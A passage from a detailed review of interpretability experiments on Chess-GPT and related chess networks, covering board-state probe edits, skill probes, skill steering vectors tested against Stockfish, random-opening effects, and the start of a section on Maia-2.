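They judged the result by legal-move probability mass instead of sampled moves. For a board B, let G be the set of tokens that would form part of a legal move, and y(v) the probability the model gives to token v. Then

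P(y | B) = sum of y(v) over all v in G

If the model gives 60% probability to the bishop on c1 and 40% to other pieces that can move, the probability mass on legal tokens is 1.0 on the real board and 0.4 on a board without the bishop. This mass equals the chance that a single sampled token is legal, but it is computed from the whole distribution without sampling. It is not directly comparable to Karvonen's rate, because it covers only one token and his rate covers a complete move of several characters.

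Without an edit, the mass averaged 0.997 on the real board and 0.410 on the altered one. The model gives about 60% of its probability to its most probable move, which explains why the baseline is almost the same as Karvonen's. Subtracting the probe vector raised the mass on the altered board to 0.888. This is slightly below Davis and Sukthankar's 92%, possibly because a size of 0.5 is too large for most of these positions by their formula.

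Davis and colleagues also added random vectors of the same length. The model's top move stayed the same 98.75% of the time with these vectors, compared with 0.05% with the probe vectors, so vector length does not explain the change in moves.

A random vector is a weak control, though. Shafran and Geva (2026) found in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* that the outputs of four general language models were sensitive to only a few directions at any one point, equivalent to about 23 to 47 out of several thousand. If chess models are similar, a random vector will mostly point in directions that barely affect the output. A harder test would be to subtract the vector for another piece on the board and check that the model's most likely move stays the same. This would show whether the effect is specific to the piece and square, or whether subtracting any probe vector changes the move.

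For another comparison, Davis and colleagues used activations from six tokens later in the same game, a technique they call patching. The edited model did badly on both boards, with a mass of 0.550 on the original and 0.620 on the later one. They conclude that these vectors contain too much information. But patching normally replaces one activation with another, and they instead added a scaled copy of the later activation to the current one, which leaves a mixture of two positions. Six tokens are also usually three single moves, so it is the other player's turn in the later position. The poor result is therefore weak evidence of what a clean replacement would do.

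Sparse autoencoders gave the weakest edits. Davis and colleagues built vectors from either the weights of a probe trained on the autoencoder's features or the difference between the average features of positions with and without the piece. In another 403,848 interventions, both kinds of vector beat the 41.0% baseline by amounts that were statistically significant but too small to matter. The probe had still classified most squares correctly, so accuracy at identifying what is on the board poorly predicts how well a vector edits it.

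### Moving several pieces at once

If the board is a sum of separate directions, edits to different squares should add up. Davis and colleagues tried this in the Scandinavian Defence, which begins 1.e4 d5. White's e-pawn can capture the pawn on d5, and the model gives this move 75.8% of its probability. They added the vectors for black pawns on d7 and e5, and subtracted those for black pawns on d5 and e7:

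u = w(d7) + w(e5) − w(d5) − w(e7)

The edit should turn the position into the one after 1.e4 e5, where a black pawn blocks White's e-pawn, which has nothing to capture. Afterward, the model assigned almost no probability to moving the e-pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn, even though the text still recorded Black's move to d5.

The new move is legal on the altered board but strange for a model of human play, since most players continue with 2.Nf3 after a real 1.e4 e5. An edit can therefore produce legal moves without making the model play the altered position as it would play the real one. Because 1.e4 e5 is an ordinary opening, a stricter test than legality could compare the model's probabilities after the edit with those it gives after the real moves.

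Editing several squares at once also works in Othello. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg changed one or more squares at a time and reduced the model's errors on the altered board to almost zero. They tried every combination of ten edit sizes per square for each test position, so this too is a best-case result rather than the performance of a method with fixed edit sizes.

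### Does the model use the direction that the edit uses?

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the Othello edits as strong evidence that the model computes a stand-in for the board and uses it to choose moves, partly because its predictions followed the altered board even when no legal game could have led to it. The chess edits support the same conclusion, especially when the model chooses moves that are legal only with the piece gone.

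The main contrary evidence comes from Balogh and Jelasity, who concluded that the board read by the probe plays no causal role in next-token prediction in most of their 24 chess models. They computed two gradients at the last layer, one showing how to change the activations to improve the probe's reading and the other showing how to change them to improve the next-token prediction. The two gradients were almost perpendicular in every model. Their cosine similarity was 0.034 in the model trained on next-token prediction with Karvonen's Lichess games.

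This result conflicts with the edits less directly than it seems to. Balogh and Jelasity measured the last layer, where Karvonen's subtraction also had almost no effect. A model could use its board representation in the middle layers to compute a move, then represent that move along other directions in the last layer. The squares that the probe classifies with the least confidence also dominate its gradient, and these may be irrelevant to the next move.

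Another of their results is harder to reconcile with a model that uses its internal board for every move. They had an opponent choose legal moves that made the probe's reading as inaccurate as possible. The same Lichess model made an illegal reply in only about 6% of these games, compared with 10.7% when the opponent moved at random. Only 19.3% of the illegal replies were legal on the board that the probe read. In the other cases, the model made an illegal move even though its last layer contained enough information about the board to rule it out. The edits show that the board a probe reads can influence the model's moves, but it may not be the only thing that determines them.

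A successful edit doesn't identify the exact direction that the model uses. Suppose a later layer responds to the pawn along a direction r. Subtracting αd changes that layer's input along r by −α(r · d), so any vector d that overlaps enough with r will work if α is large enough. For example, in Chawla and colleagues' models trained on two variants of Othello, the probe vectors for the two games had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67, an angle of nearly 50 degrees. Yet one game's vectors edited the other game's board almost as well as that game's own vectors did.

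The best vectors for reading and for editing should also differ for a general reason. Positions with a pawn on c2 tend to come earlier in the game, so the average difference between activations with and without the pawn includes some information about the stage of the game. A probe can improve its accuracy by discounting such variation, which tilts its weights away from the average difference. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a series of vectors between the average difference and the probe's weights, for truthfulness and sentiment in three general language models. They compared the vectors at sizes that disturbed unrelated text equally. In all six cases, the vectors that steered best were closer to the average difference than those that read best. For truthfulness, the best reading vector had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the average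 difference, while for sentiment the two were about equal.

Karvonen and Davis et al. edited the board using probe weights or autoencoder features rather than the plain average difference, so a better vector may exist. Shafran and Geva's results also suggest this. When they restricted probes to directions that affect the output, steering improved by 17 to 118% across models, while detection accuracy fell by 3%. Chess-GPT's 92% may therefore be due as much to a poorly chosen vector as to a flawed internal board.

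The separate directions may be built from more basic parts. Lee and colleagues fitted Othello-GPT with a probe that has one vector for each square and one for each possible content, and combines them by multiplication. They could recover the ordinary linear probes from its parameters, and edits based on it worked about as well as edits based on those probes. On this account, the model represents "my disc on d3" as a product of "d3" and "mine" rather than as an independent direction. Successful edits along the separate directions are compatible with both descriptions.

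The most serious doubt is that an edit might produce the right moves through a mechanism that the model never uses in real games. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes such mechanisms as hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but become active and affect the output after an intervention. Chess edits could trigger them because the edited activations represent a board without the pawn while the text still implies that the pawn is there, a mismatch that never occurs in an ordinary game.

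Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for this problem in general language models. They restricted the units after the edited layer to the range of values seen on natural inputs and checked whether the edit still worked. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on activity outside that range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, where they had optimised the edit but barred it from using the direction that normally carries the information. Karvonen's subtraction is much simpler, so the low figures are probably a better guide to how it behaves. The check can miss pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual. A more direct test for chess would compare activity in the later layers after an edit with activity in the same layers during real games that reached the altered position.

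## Reading a player's strength from the activations

The position on the board determines which moves are legal, but not which one a player will choose. Strong and weak players often choose differently in the same position, so a model can predict the next character better if it can estimate the players' strength. Without an estimate, its best prediction is an average of what strong and weak players would write, weighted by how common each group is. If the earlier moves suggest that a player is strong, giving more weight to strong players' choices lowers the training loss.

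Karvonen therefore expected Chess-GPT to estimate skill. In a 2017 precedent, researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Linear probes on that network classified the reviews as positive or negative better than any earlier method.

### How evidence about skill adds up

Suppose that every player is either strong or weak. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that White is strong are

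log [P(strong | moves) / P(weak | moves)] = log [P(strong) / P(weak)] + sum over White's moves of [log p(move | strong) − log p(move | weak)]

The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, which depends only on how common strong players are. Each p(move) is the probability of that move given the moves before it. A move raises the total if strong players would choose it more often than weak players would in that position. A move that everyone would make, such as recapturing a queen, hardly changes the total.

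Here is an example with three invented moves and invented probabilities, using natural logarithms:

| White's move | p if strong | p if weak | Difference of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develops a knight | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.18 |
| Prevents a threat that is still two moves away | 0.20 | 0.05 | +1.39 |
| Leaves a pawn undefended | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.69 |

If strong and weak players are equally common, the prior log-odds are 0 and the total after the three moves is 0.88. The odds are then e^0.88, or about 2.4 to 1, so the probability that White is strong is about 71%. The undefended pawn lowers this probability, but strong players sometimes leave pawns undefended too.

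Small differences add up over a long game. If a strong player's moves each add only 0.1 to the log-odds on average, 25 of them add 2.5, which gives odds of about 12 to 1. So it makes sense to look for skill late in the game, as Karvonen did. The formula describes an ideal observer who knows how often each group plays each move. It doesn't imply that Chess-GPT computes such a sum, or that it stores the result along a single direction.

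### An average error of 150 points

Karvonen's first skill probe used regression to predict White's rating from the activations at the full stops in turns 25 to 35. Its predictions were off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 points for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

Both errors look small because the ratings are close together. Most of the games have ratings between 1,550 and 1,900, so a probe that gave every player the average rating would seldom be far off. Its average error can be estimated from the code in *chess_llm_interpretability*, which sorts the games into six equally large groups by White's rating and keeps only the lowest and the highest for the skill probe. In an early run, Karvonen used cut-offs of 1,516 and 2,029. If these are the limits of the two outer groups and the ratings follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation is about 265 points,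 and always guessing the mean gives an average error of about 210.

By this estimate, the probe on the untrained network did no better than a guess that ignores the game. The trained network's activations reduced the error by about 30%.

Networks built to predict ratings provide a standard of comparison. Omori and Tadepalli (2024), in *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, trained one on 80% of 1.2 million Lichess games and tested it on the rest. Their network receives the board after each move and predicts both players' ratings. Without clock times, its average error was 239 points, compared with 346 for always guessing the mean rating. Adding the time left on each player's clock reduced the error to 182.

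A weighted sum of Chess-GPT's activations reduced the error in estimating players' ratings by about as much as a network trained specifically to estimate them from the moves alone. The comparison is rough, because the games differ and the ratings in Omori and Tadepalli's data vary more. Their baseline also looks too weak, because they give a standard deviation of 366 points, but the squared error they report for guessing the mean corresponds to a standard deviation of 428.

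No method could bring the error to zero, because a rating can lag behind the true strength of someone who is new or improving quickly, and a strong player can play badly on a given day.

### Weak players against strong ones

Karvonen trained a second probe to tell players rated below 1,550 from those rated above 2,050, because the narrow range of ratings made the regression hard to judge. It classified 90.5% of cases correctly for the 16-layer model and 88.6% for the 8-layer model. The best probes on untrained networks reached 69.3% and 70.2%. The early run, with slightly different cut-offs, gave 89.2% and 88.0%, against about 66% for untrained networks.

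These percentages may reflect the same amount of information as an average error of 150 points, though they sound more impressive. If we again assume that the ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 265, and that the regression's errors are normal too, an average error of 150 points implies a correlation of about 0.7 between predicted and actual ratings. Predictions that accurate would put about 91% of the players in the two outer groups on the correct side of the average, almost exactly the second probe's result.

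The second task is easier because it leaves out the middle two thirds or so of players, if the cut-offs mark the outer sixths. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% under the Elo formula. Telling two players that far apart from each other is much easier than telling a 1,700 player from a 1,900 player, which Karvonen calls "intrinsically difficult".

Leaving out the middle rating groups also limits what the result can show about how the network represents skill. A probe could separate the two outer groups by a feature that is common below 1,550 and rare above 2,050 but unrelated to differences between 1,700 and 1,900. If the network represented rating along a continuous axis, the activations of players in the four middle groups would fall between those of the outer groups along the same direction, in order of rating. Karvonen does not report this test, although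 the data include the middle groups. The regression is some evidence for a graded representation, but a probe that detected only very weak and very strong players would also reduce the average error.

### Skill becomes readable after the board

A test file in *chess_llm_interpretability* lists the expected accuracy at each layer of the 8-layer model after a short training run on 5,000 games. The tests accept deviations of up to three points, so small differences between layers mean little.

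| Layer | Squares correct (%) | Weak or strong correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5 | 64.5 |
| 2 | 74.6 | 66.3 |
| 3 | 76.8 | 64.1 |
| 4 | 80.3 | 70.9 |
| 5 | 86.3 | 82.0 |
| 6 | 98.1 | 83.8 |
| 7 | 97.8 | 87.6 |
| 8 | 96.1 | 87.8 |

In the first three layers, the skill probe does no better than a probe on an untrained network. Its accuracy rises most between layers 4 and 5, as the pieces are becoming readable, and keeps rising after the board probe's accuracy has peaked. This order is plausible if the network evaluates each move in the position where it was played. It would have to compute the positions first, and attention heads in later layers could then collect evidence from many earlier moves. The table shows only the order in which the two kinds of information become readable, not whether one depends on the other.

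In the full run, skill was most readable at the last layer of both models. Karvonen suggests that the network works out the board and a range of possible moves in parallel with an estimate of the player's skill, and that this estimate then influences the choice of move in the final layers. This would explain why skill remains readable to the end while the board becomes slightly less readable. But the last layer's activations also determine the probabilities of the next character. If strong and weak players tend to reach different kinds of positions by turn 25, the likely next moves also differ, and a probe could pick up that difference even if the model had no separate estimate of skill.

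Skill probes on the untrained networks also become more accurate with depth, which is harder to explain because random layers have learned nothing about chess. Karvonen calls this "peculiar" and leaves it unexplained. One possible explanation is that random attention heads mix the earlier characters together. Each layer would then add another random blend of the game's text to the vector at the full stop, where the probe reads, so the vector would contain more information about the whole game at deeper layers. A probe could use this to estimate, for example, how often the text contains captures or checks.

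Such counts seem to carry information about ratings. *Chess-rating-predictions*, a hobby project by the GitHub user floatingtrees, compared three models at predicting Lichess ratings. A bag-of-words model, which counts the items in a text and ignores their order, did worse than a transformer but much better than a recurrent network. A probe trained directly on character counts would show how much of the untrained networks' 70% comes from those counts.

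### What else the probe might be reading

Karvonen acknowledges in the blog post that the network may have learned a feature "mostly correlated with skill". Neither the post nor the paper reports a test that holds the opponent's rating, the opening or the time control fixed, and no later work on Chess-GPT appears to include one.

The opponent's strength is probably the most serious of these confounds, because players with similar ratings are matched against each other (*Quantifying human performance in chess*, 2022). The probe's label is White's rating, but a feature for the general level of the game would predict it almost as well. The quality of play doesn't cleanly separate the two players either, since the blog Chess Village found that White's and Black's average errors within a game are closely related.

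Omori and Tadepalli withheld each player's rating when their network predicted the other's, so that it could not simply output a similar number. But the network still received both players' moves. In one game, it predicted ratings of 1,459 and 1,460 for players actually rated 2,922 and 3,163. One game is weak evidence, but we would expect this result if the network were rating the game instead of the individual players.

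One could test Chess-GPT's probe on games between players of very different strength and see whose rating it follows. The data preparation code already records both players' rating groups, so the test would need only enough mismatched games. Estimating each player's strength separately would help the model, because White and Black take turns and a strong player's next move should differ from a weak player's. But mismatched games are rare enough that a single estimate for both players may be almost as useful in training.

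The opening could also reveal the player's rating. Players of different strengths may prefer different openings, and the first moves are still in the text at turn 25. The probe does respond to unusual openings, since it classifies nearly all games that begin with random moves as low skill. The untrained baseline does not rule out this shortcut, because a trained network can recognise an opening much more reliably than an untrained one can. Kutasov and Steinberg's features for check also beat an untrained baseline, even though they depended on a plus sign in the text. A better control would be to train and test the probe on games with the same opening.

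Time controls complicate the estimate because a strong player in a hurry can make the same mistakes as a weaker player with more time. Chess-GPT's text contains neither the time control nor the clock times. Adding clock times to Omori and Tadepalli's network reduced its average error by 92 points in bullet games, which last at most about three minutes per player, but by only 34 points in the slowest games. Without clock times, the network's error in the very fastest games was 269 points, compared with 250 for guessing the mean. Some of Chess-GPT's errors may therefore come from the missing clock times rather than from a poor representation of skill. The typical range of ratings also differs between time controls, so a probe could gain some accuracy by detecting fast games.

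Recent blunders alone are a less likely explanation. A common measure of blunders is centipawn loss, which *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) defines as the engine's evaluation after its best move minus its evaluation after the move actually played, in hundredths of a pawn. Chess Village found that a player's average centipawn loss in one game is a poor predictor of their rating. A project at the Erdős Institute found no strong correlation between performance in a single game and Elo, and reached average errors of 167 to 180 points only by combining several games. *Predicting chess player rating based on a single game* had more success with single games by using 30 features of the play. Since average centipawn loss in one game predicts rating so poorly, a probe with an error of 150 points after part of a game is probably using more than mistakes. The extra information could be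 the kinds of moves that strong players choose, but it could also be the opening.

Knowing that a player is behind on the board should not help much in predicting their strength either. Because opponents are matched, weak and strong players should be losing at turn 25 about equally often.

The results apply only to fairly long games, and players who lose quickly are mostly missing from the sample. The code removes about half of the games, those shorter than 365 characters, and then drops the quarter with the fewest moves. It cuts the remaining games to 365 characters, so the probe can't use their final length. The code also splits the data by game, not by player, so one person's games can appear in both the training and the test set. The probe has only a few hundred weights, though, so recognising individual players is unlikely to improve its accuracy much.

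For a model that predicts text, the opening and Black's moves are valid evidence of White's skill. If an opening is more common among strong players, it belongs in the sum of log differences like any other choice, and when players are matched by rating, Black's moves are evidence about White too. The harder problem is that the probe is itself a weighted sum. The network might store the opening, the number of checks and the quality of recent moves along separate directions without combining them. A probe trained on ratings would learn to add them up, so it would be accurate even if Chess-GPT had no single quantity for skill. One could investigate this by training a probe on games with one opening and testing it on games with another. The probe should still work if its direction represents skill itself, but not if it depends on the opening.

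## Changing how well the model plays

If Chess-GPT uses an estimate of skill when it predicts moves, shifting that estimate should make it play better or worse. Karvonen tested this by adding a skill vector to the activations of both models and having them play thousands of games against Stockfish level 0. A change in strength would show that the vector affects play, but not that it represents skill alone, because a vector that mixes skill with the choice of opening could also change the model's strength.

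### Two skill vectors

One vector comes from the skill probe, which has 512 weights for "low skill" and 512 for "high skill". The vector is the difference between them:

v = w(high) − w(low)

The probe has only two classes, so its log-odds of "high" against "low" equal v · x. Adding v to the activations x therefore raises the log-odds more than adding any other vector of the same length would.

The other is a contrastive vector, which needs no probe. Karvonen computed it from 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, between turns 25 and 35 in both cases:

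v = mean(strong) − mean(weak)

With either vector, the edit is again x′ = x + αv, where a positive α should raise the model's skill and a negative α lower it. Since v is the same in every position, Karvonen could add it to the bias of a layer's MLP, a constant that the layer already adds to the residual stream. The edit then requires no extra computation and applies to every character of the game. The edit worked at all stages of the game, although the vectors came from turns 25 to 35.

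Too large an α disrupts the model's play, as it did in the board edits, so Karvonen required more than 98% of the edited model's moves to be legal.

### Results against Stockfish

The table gives the best results for each model over 5,000 games, as the percentage of points won.

| Start of the game | Model | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16 layers | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
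| Normal | 8 layers | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 20 random moves | 16 layers | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 20 random moves | 8 layers | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The unedited models score about four to six points more from the normal start than in the earlier matches. A likely reason is that Karvonen limited Stockfish to 100,000 search steps per move here, instead of 0.1 seconds. If a game was still running after 90 turns, the side that Stockfish judged to be ahead by more than a pawn won, and if neither side was that far ahead, the game counted as a draw.

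From the normal start, the larger model gains only 2.7 points. The standard error of a score p over n games is at most √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.65 points for each of the two scores and 0.91 points for their difference. The gain is about three standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 4.5 points. If the vector had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 0.3% of the time. The smaller model's gain of 5.2 points is more than five standard errors.

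This calculation leaves out the choice of settings. Karvonen tried various layers and values of α and reported the best result for each case, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of the neural-network chess engine Leela Chess Zero, avoids this problem by choosing the strength of each edit on one set of puzzles and measuring its effect on another. The larger model's gain is probably real even so, because if 20 settings with no effect had each been tested over 5,000 games, the chance of any coming out three standard errors ahead would be only about 3%. But the gain is small, worth about 23 points by the Elo formula, and the smaller model's is worth about 36.

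Karvonen attributes the small gains to the models being weaker than the average player in the training games. A model that already plays as well as it can will gain little from predicting the moves of even stronger players.

### Contrastive activations and probe weights

Karvonen writes that contrastive activations were more successful than the probe's weights in every skill test. The published win rates support this for raising skill but not for lowering it:

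| Edit | Contrastive: layers, α | Win rate (%) | Probe: layers, α | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise, 16 layers, random moves | 11–15, 0.1 | 43.2 | 13–15, 2.5 | 42.2 |
| Raise, 8 layers, random moves | 4–7, 0.1 | 31.3 | 5–7, 0.6 | 24.7 |
| Lower, 16 layers, normal start | 1–15, −0.1 | 11.9 | 7–15, −1.1 | 7.9 |
| Lower, 8 layers, normal start | 3–7, −0.2 | 5.5 | 5–7, −1.2 | 3.8 |

(The numbering appears to start at zero, so 7 and 15 are the last layers.)

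The contrastive vector was clearly better than the probe's vector at raising skill only in the smaller model. In the larger model, the resulting win rates differed by one percentage point, about one standard error if each vector was tested over 5,000 games. The probe's vector was better at lowering skill, reducing the win rate further in both models. Sadeghi and Becker's finding that average differences steer better than probe weights therefore only partly holds here.

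The values of α for the two vectors are not comparable, because Karvonen scaled the probe's vector to length 1 and left the contrastive vector at its original length. The script in *chess_llm_interpretability* makes the contrastive vector longer than the formula suggests. It sums the activations at all of White's moves from about turn 25 onward, then divides by the number of games instead of the number of moves. There are about ten such moves per game, so the vector is roughly ten times the difference between the two averages.

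If the published vectors came from this script, α = 0.1 shifts a layer's output by about the distance between the average activations for strong and weak games. This is a moderate change at any one layer, but the residual stream carries each addition forward, so editing four or five layers moves the final activations by more than that distance.

### Why weaker play is weak evidence

Subtracting the vector has a far larger effect than adding it. In games from the normal starting position, subtracting it lowers both models' ratings by about 490 Elo points. Almost any disturbance to a chess network can make it play worse, so this drop is not the best evidence that the vector represents skill.

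The large drop in skill also came from bigger edits than the small gain did. In the larger model, Karvonen subtracted the vector at 15 layers but added it at five, with the same α. In the smaller model, subtraction used one more layer than addition and twice the α.

The requirement of 98% legal moves rules out severe damage to the model, but not milder damage. Without an edit, 0.2% of the larger model's moves are illegal, so the requirement allows almost ten times as many. Over 40 moves, a 2% illegal-move rate would produce at least one illegal attempt in 55% of games, compared with 8% at the normal rate. Karvonen doesn't report how close the edited models came to this limit.

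Testing a random vector of the same length would show how much of the loss comes from disturbance alone. Neither Karvonen's paper nor *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* reports such a test. Davis and colleagues found that random vectors almost never changed the top move of another model, which suggests that they would do little damage here too. But those experiments edited the board representation, so the result may not hold for skill.

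Other work on chess networks has included this control. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* compared each steering vector for Leela Chess Zero with 50 random vectors, tuning their strength in the same way. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) edited Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves for a stated rating. They used positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest ratings but finds the best move at higher ones. Amplifying sparse-autoencoder features for relevant chess concepts raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying random features raised it to 16.3%.

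A tuned edit to random features, with no intended meaning, improved Maia-2's score by about two points. That is not far below the 2.7 points that the larger Chess-GPT gained from the normal start. The measures differ, but without a random control, Chess-GPT's small gains are weak evidence that the meaning of the edit matters. The gains of 15.6 and 26.5 points after random openings are much harder to attribute to an arbitrary edit.

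Random vectors can also be too weak a control. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* describes a stricter control for its pin direction, which is a direction for the broader idea of a king standing in line with an enemy rook, bishop or queen. This second direction was nearly perpendicular to the first, yet it changed the network's evaluations more at the same size. A similar control for skill could divide the same 4,000 games into two groups at random, then scale the difference between the group averages to the length of the skill vector. Real games would vary along this direction, but it would have no systematic connection with rating.

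One could also test how well the weakened model predicts moves in real games. If subtracting the vector makes Chess-GPT imitate weaker players, it should get better at predicting the moves of low-rated players, whereas general damage should make it worse at predicting everyone's moves. Karvonen measured only the results of games, which can't distinguish the two explanations.

### Imitating weak players

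The random openings began as a test of whether Chess-GPT could play games very unlike its training data. With these openings, the larger model's score fell from 69.6% to 16.7% and the smaller model's from 49.6% to 15.7%. This looks like evidence that the models had learned only superficial patterns from ordinary games.

Karvonen attributes this to the models' training. Chess-GPT was trained to predict how a game record continues, and a game that opens with 20 random moves was probably not played by strong players, so a good prediction is a legal but weak move. In the blog post, Karvonen compares this to GPT-3, an early large language model that answered nonsense questions with more nonsense, since that is often what follows such questions in text. GPT-3 could express doubt when the prompt told it to reply "yo be real" to nonsense questions.

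The skill probe supports this account. Karvonen ran it on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as low skill. About half of the games in the probe's ordinary data are low skill.

Adding the skill vector then restored about half of the lost strength. The larger model recovered 26.5 of the 52.9 points it had lost (50%), and the smaller model recovered 15.6 of 33.9 (46%). In Elo, they recovered about 230 and 155 points, around 55% of the loss in both models. These gains are several times larger than those from the normal starting position, as one would expect if the models were predicting much weaker play after random openings.

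The 99.4% figure is less informative than it seems. The probe must classify every game as either low skill or high skill, even a strange one. Karvonen trained it on ordinary games, in which odd moves are a sign of weak players, so it might classify any unfamiliar text as low skill, whether or not the network goes on to predict weak moves.

### Do random openings even out the game?

If the random opening moves often leave one side with a winning position, luck decides more of the games and every player's score moves toward 50%. In that case, 43.2% might be close to the best possible score, and the edit may have worked better than it appears.

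Karvonen responded to this objection by having different levels of Stockfish play each other at 0.01 seconds per move. Each entry in the table gives the higher level's score over 5,000 games.

| Match | No random moves | 20 random moves | 40 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 against level 0 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| Level 15 against level 9 | 65.5 | 72.8 | 67.5 |

The margin of error is about one point. After 20 random moves, the stronger side's advantage was unchanged in one match and larger in the other, so there is no sign that random moves generally even out the chances. However, the stronger side always played White, and Karvonen notes that a random position may favour the side that moves first. That could hide a small shift toward 50%.

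A pull toward 50% could not explain the collapse, because it could lower the larger model's score of 69.6% only as far as 50%, and the observed score is 16.7%. It also could not explain the gain from the skill vector, because the games with and without the edit both began with random moves.

The Stockfish games do not show whether random positions are harder for a model of human play, because Stockfish computes its moves from the current position, whether or not that position resembles earlier games.

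### Three readings of the recovery

Karvonen interprets the recovery as the release of suppressed ability. In this view, the models could play better after a random opening, but they predict weak moves because the game looks weak. The vector might instead give the models ability they lacked, or it might correct activations that the strange opening had pushed outside the range in which the later layers work well.

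A comparison between the two models supports the explanation that their ability is suppressed after random openings. From the normal start, their scores are 20 points apart. After random openings, the unedited models score 16.7% and 15.7%, a difference well within sampling error. This is what we would expect if both were imitating the same weak players, because the larger model's extra ability would go unused. With the vector added, the gap widens again to about 12 points. Karvonen also suggests that the larger model gains more because it has more latent ability.

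Jiao and colleagues provide independent evidence that a network can play badly without losing the relevant information. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts on Maia-2, and the probes' average accuracy was about 96% and nearly constant across the ratings the model was set to imitate. Unlike Chess-GPT, however, Maia-2 receives the rating as an input, so the same may not be true of Chess-GPT.

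The idea that the vector adds ability is the least plausible of the three. The vector is the same 512 numbers in every position, so any information about which move is good in the current one must come from the model. The vector could still add a general preference that helps against Stockfish level 0, such as one for captures, but such a preference should also help from the normal starting position, where the gains were small.

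Unfamiliar input is harder to rule out as a cause. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports a similar loss in a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned from Stockfish's evaluations and so was not trained to imitate weak players. Its rating was 2,054 in ordinary fast games on Lichess but only 1,539 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. The paper attributes the drop to the difference between these games and the training data. The drop of 515 points is a rough figure because the two ratings come from separate pools, but it is at least as large as the loss of about 420 points that the larger Chess-GPT showed after random openings.

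A network can follow the rules in unfamiliar positions and still lose some of its playing strength. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer that consistently chose valid moves in positions very unlike its training data. It also found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. In Fischer random chess, though, it was weaker than programs that search ahead.

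Both effects may occur in Chess-GPT. About half of the loss remains after the edit, and Karvonen says it is hard to tell whether the models generalise poorly to such games or have further ability that a better edit could bring out. The restored half is also hard to interpret, because if strong players' games are more regular, the skill vector may also point from unusual games toward ordinary ones.

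Real games between weak players could distinguish the two explanations. Chess-GPT could take over such a game at turn 25, with and without the skill vector. Such games are ordinary training material, so a large gain from the vector would have to come from suppressed ability. In a second experiment, one could subtract the average activation in games with random openings from the average in ordinary games by weak players. If adding the resulting vector helped as much as the skill vector did, unfamiliar input would be the better explanation. Karvonen reports neither experiment.

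### The nearest replication

No one appears to have independently repeated the skill edits on Chess-GPT. The closest attempt is *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*, a project by the Hugging Face user HaileyStorm, who trained two new 50-million-parameter models on Lichess games. One is a transformer, and the other uses Mamba, an architecture that carries forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention heads to retrieve information from earlier text.

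Twenty random moves lowered these models' scores much less. The transformer's score fell from 71.2% to 42.4% and Mamba's from 74.9% to 45.6%, losses of about 210 and 220 Elo points. HaileyStorm credits cleaner data and the use of Lichess games instead of games that Stockfish played against itself. The second reason cannot explain the difference from Karvonen's published results, because those models were also trained on Lichess games.

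The selection of games may matter more. White won every game in HaileyStorm's training data and was never rated below 1,300. If the models played White, they had seen few examples of very weak play to imitate, so the smaller loss fits Karvonen's explanation. It also fits HaileyStorm's interpretation, that the models generalise better. HaileyStorm also used a different opponent, a version of Leela Chess Zero slightly weaker than Stockfish level 0. Leela's neural network might itself play worse in strange positions.

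HaileyStorm also inserted ten random moves at different points in the game. Both models did better the later the random moves came. If the models estimate skill from all the moves so far, sensible moves before the random ones would partly offset the evidence of weak play. But a model may also already be ahead when the random moves come late, which could explain the better results.

The project's steering vector was the average activation in games the model had won minus the average in games it had lost, calculated separately for different stages of the game. Adding it to Mamba gave mixed results, with slight improvements in some conditions. This is at most weak evidence against Karvonen's result, since a model can win or lose without any change in the skill of the players it is imitating. HaileyStorm also used the same weight for every layer and stage of the game, and expected better results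 from tuning the weight separately for each.

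## Chess models that are told the player's rating

Chess-GPT can only infer skill from the moves, so two games that suggest different levels of skill also differ in their text and usually in the positions they reach. Other chess networks receive the players' ratings as input. With such a network, a researcher can change the stated rating while keeping the position and weights fixed, then compare the activations. This rules out openings and time controls as explanations for any difference, whereas they might explain a difference in Chess-GPT.

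The best-studied networks of this kind are the Maia models, which predict the move a human would play instead of the strongest move. The first Maia was nine separate networks, one for each range of ratings, and their predictions were not very consistent across ratings. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Maia-2* that the probability of the correct move rose steadily from the weakest network to the strongest in only about 1% of positions. With their replacement, a single network that takes the rating as an input, the probability rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions.

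### Eleven rating categories in Maia-2

Maia-2 processes the board before it uses the rating. A convolutional network, the kind commonly used for images, receives the pieces, the side to move and the castling rights as a stack of 8×8 grids. It turns them into eight new grids, and each becomes a token, a vector of 1,024 numbers.

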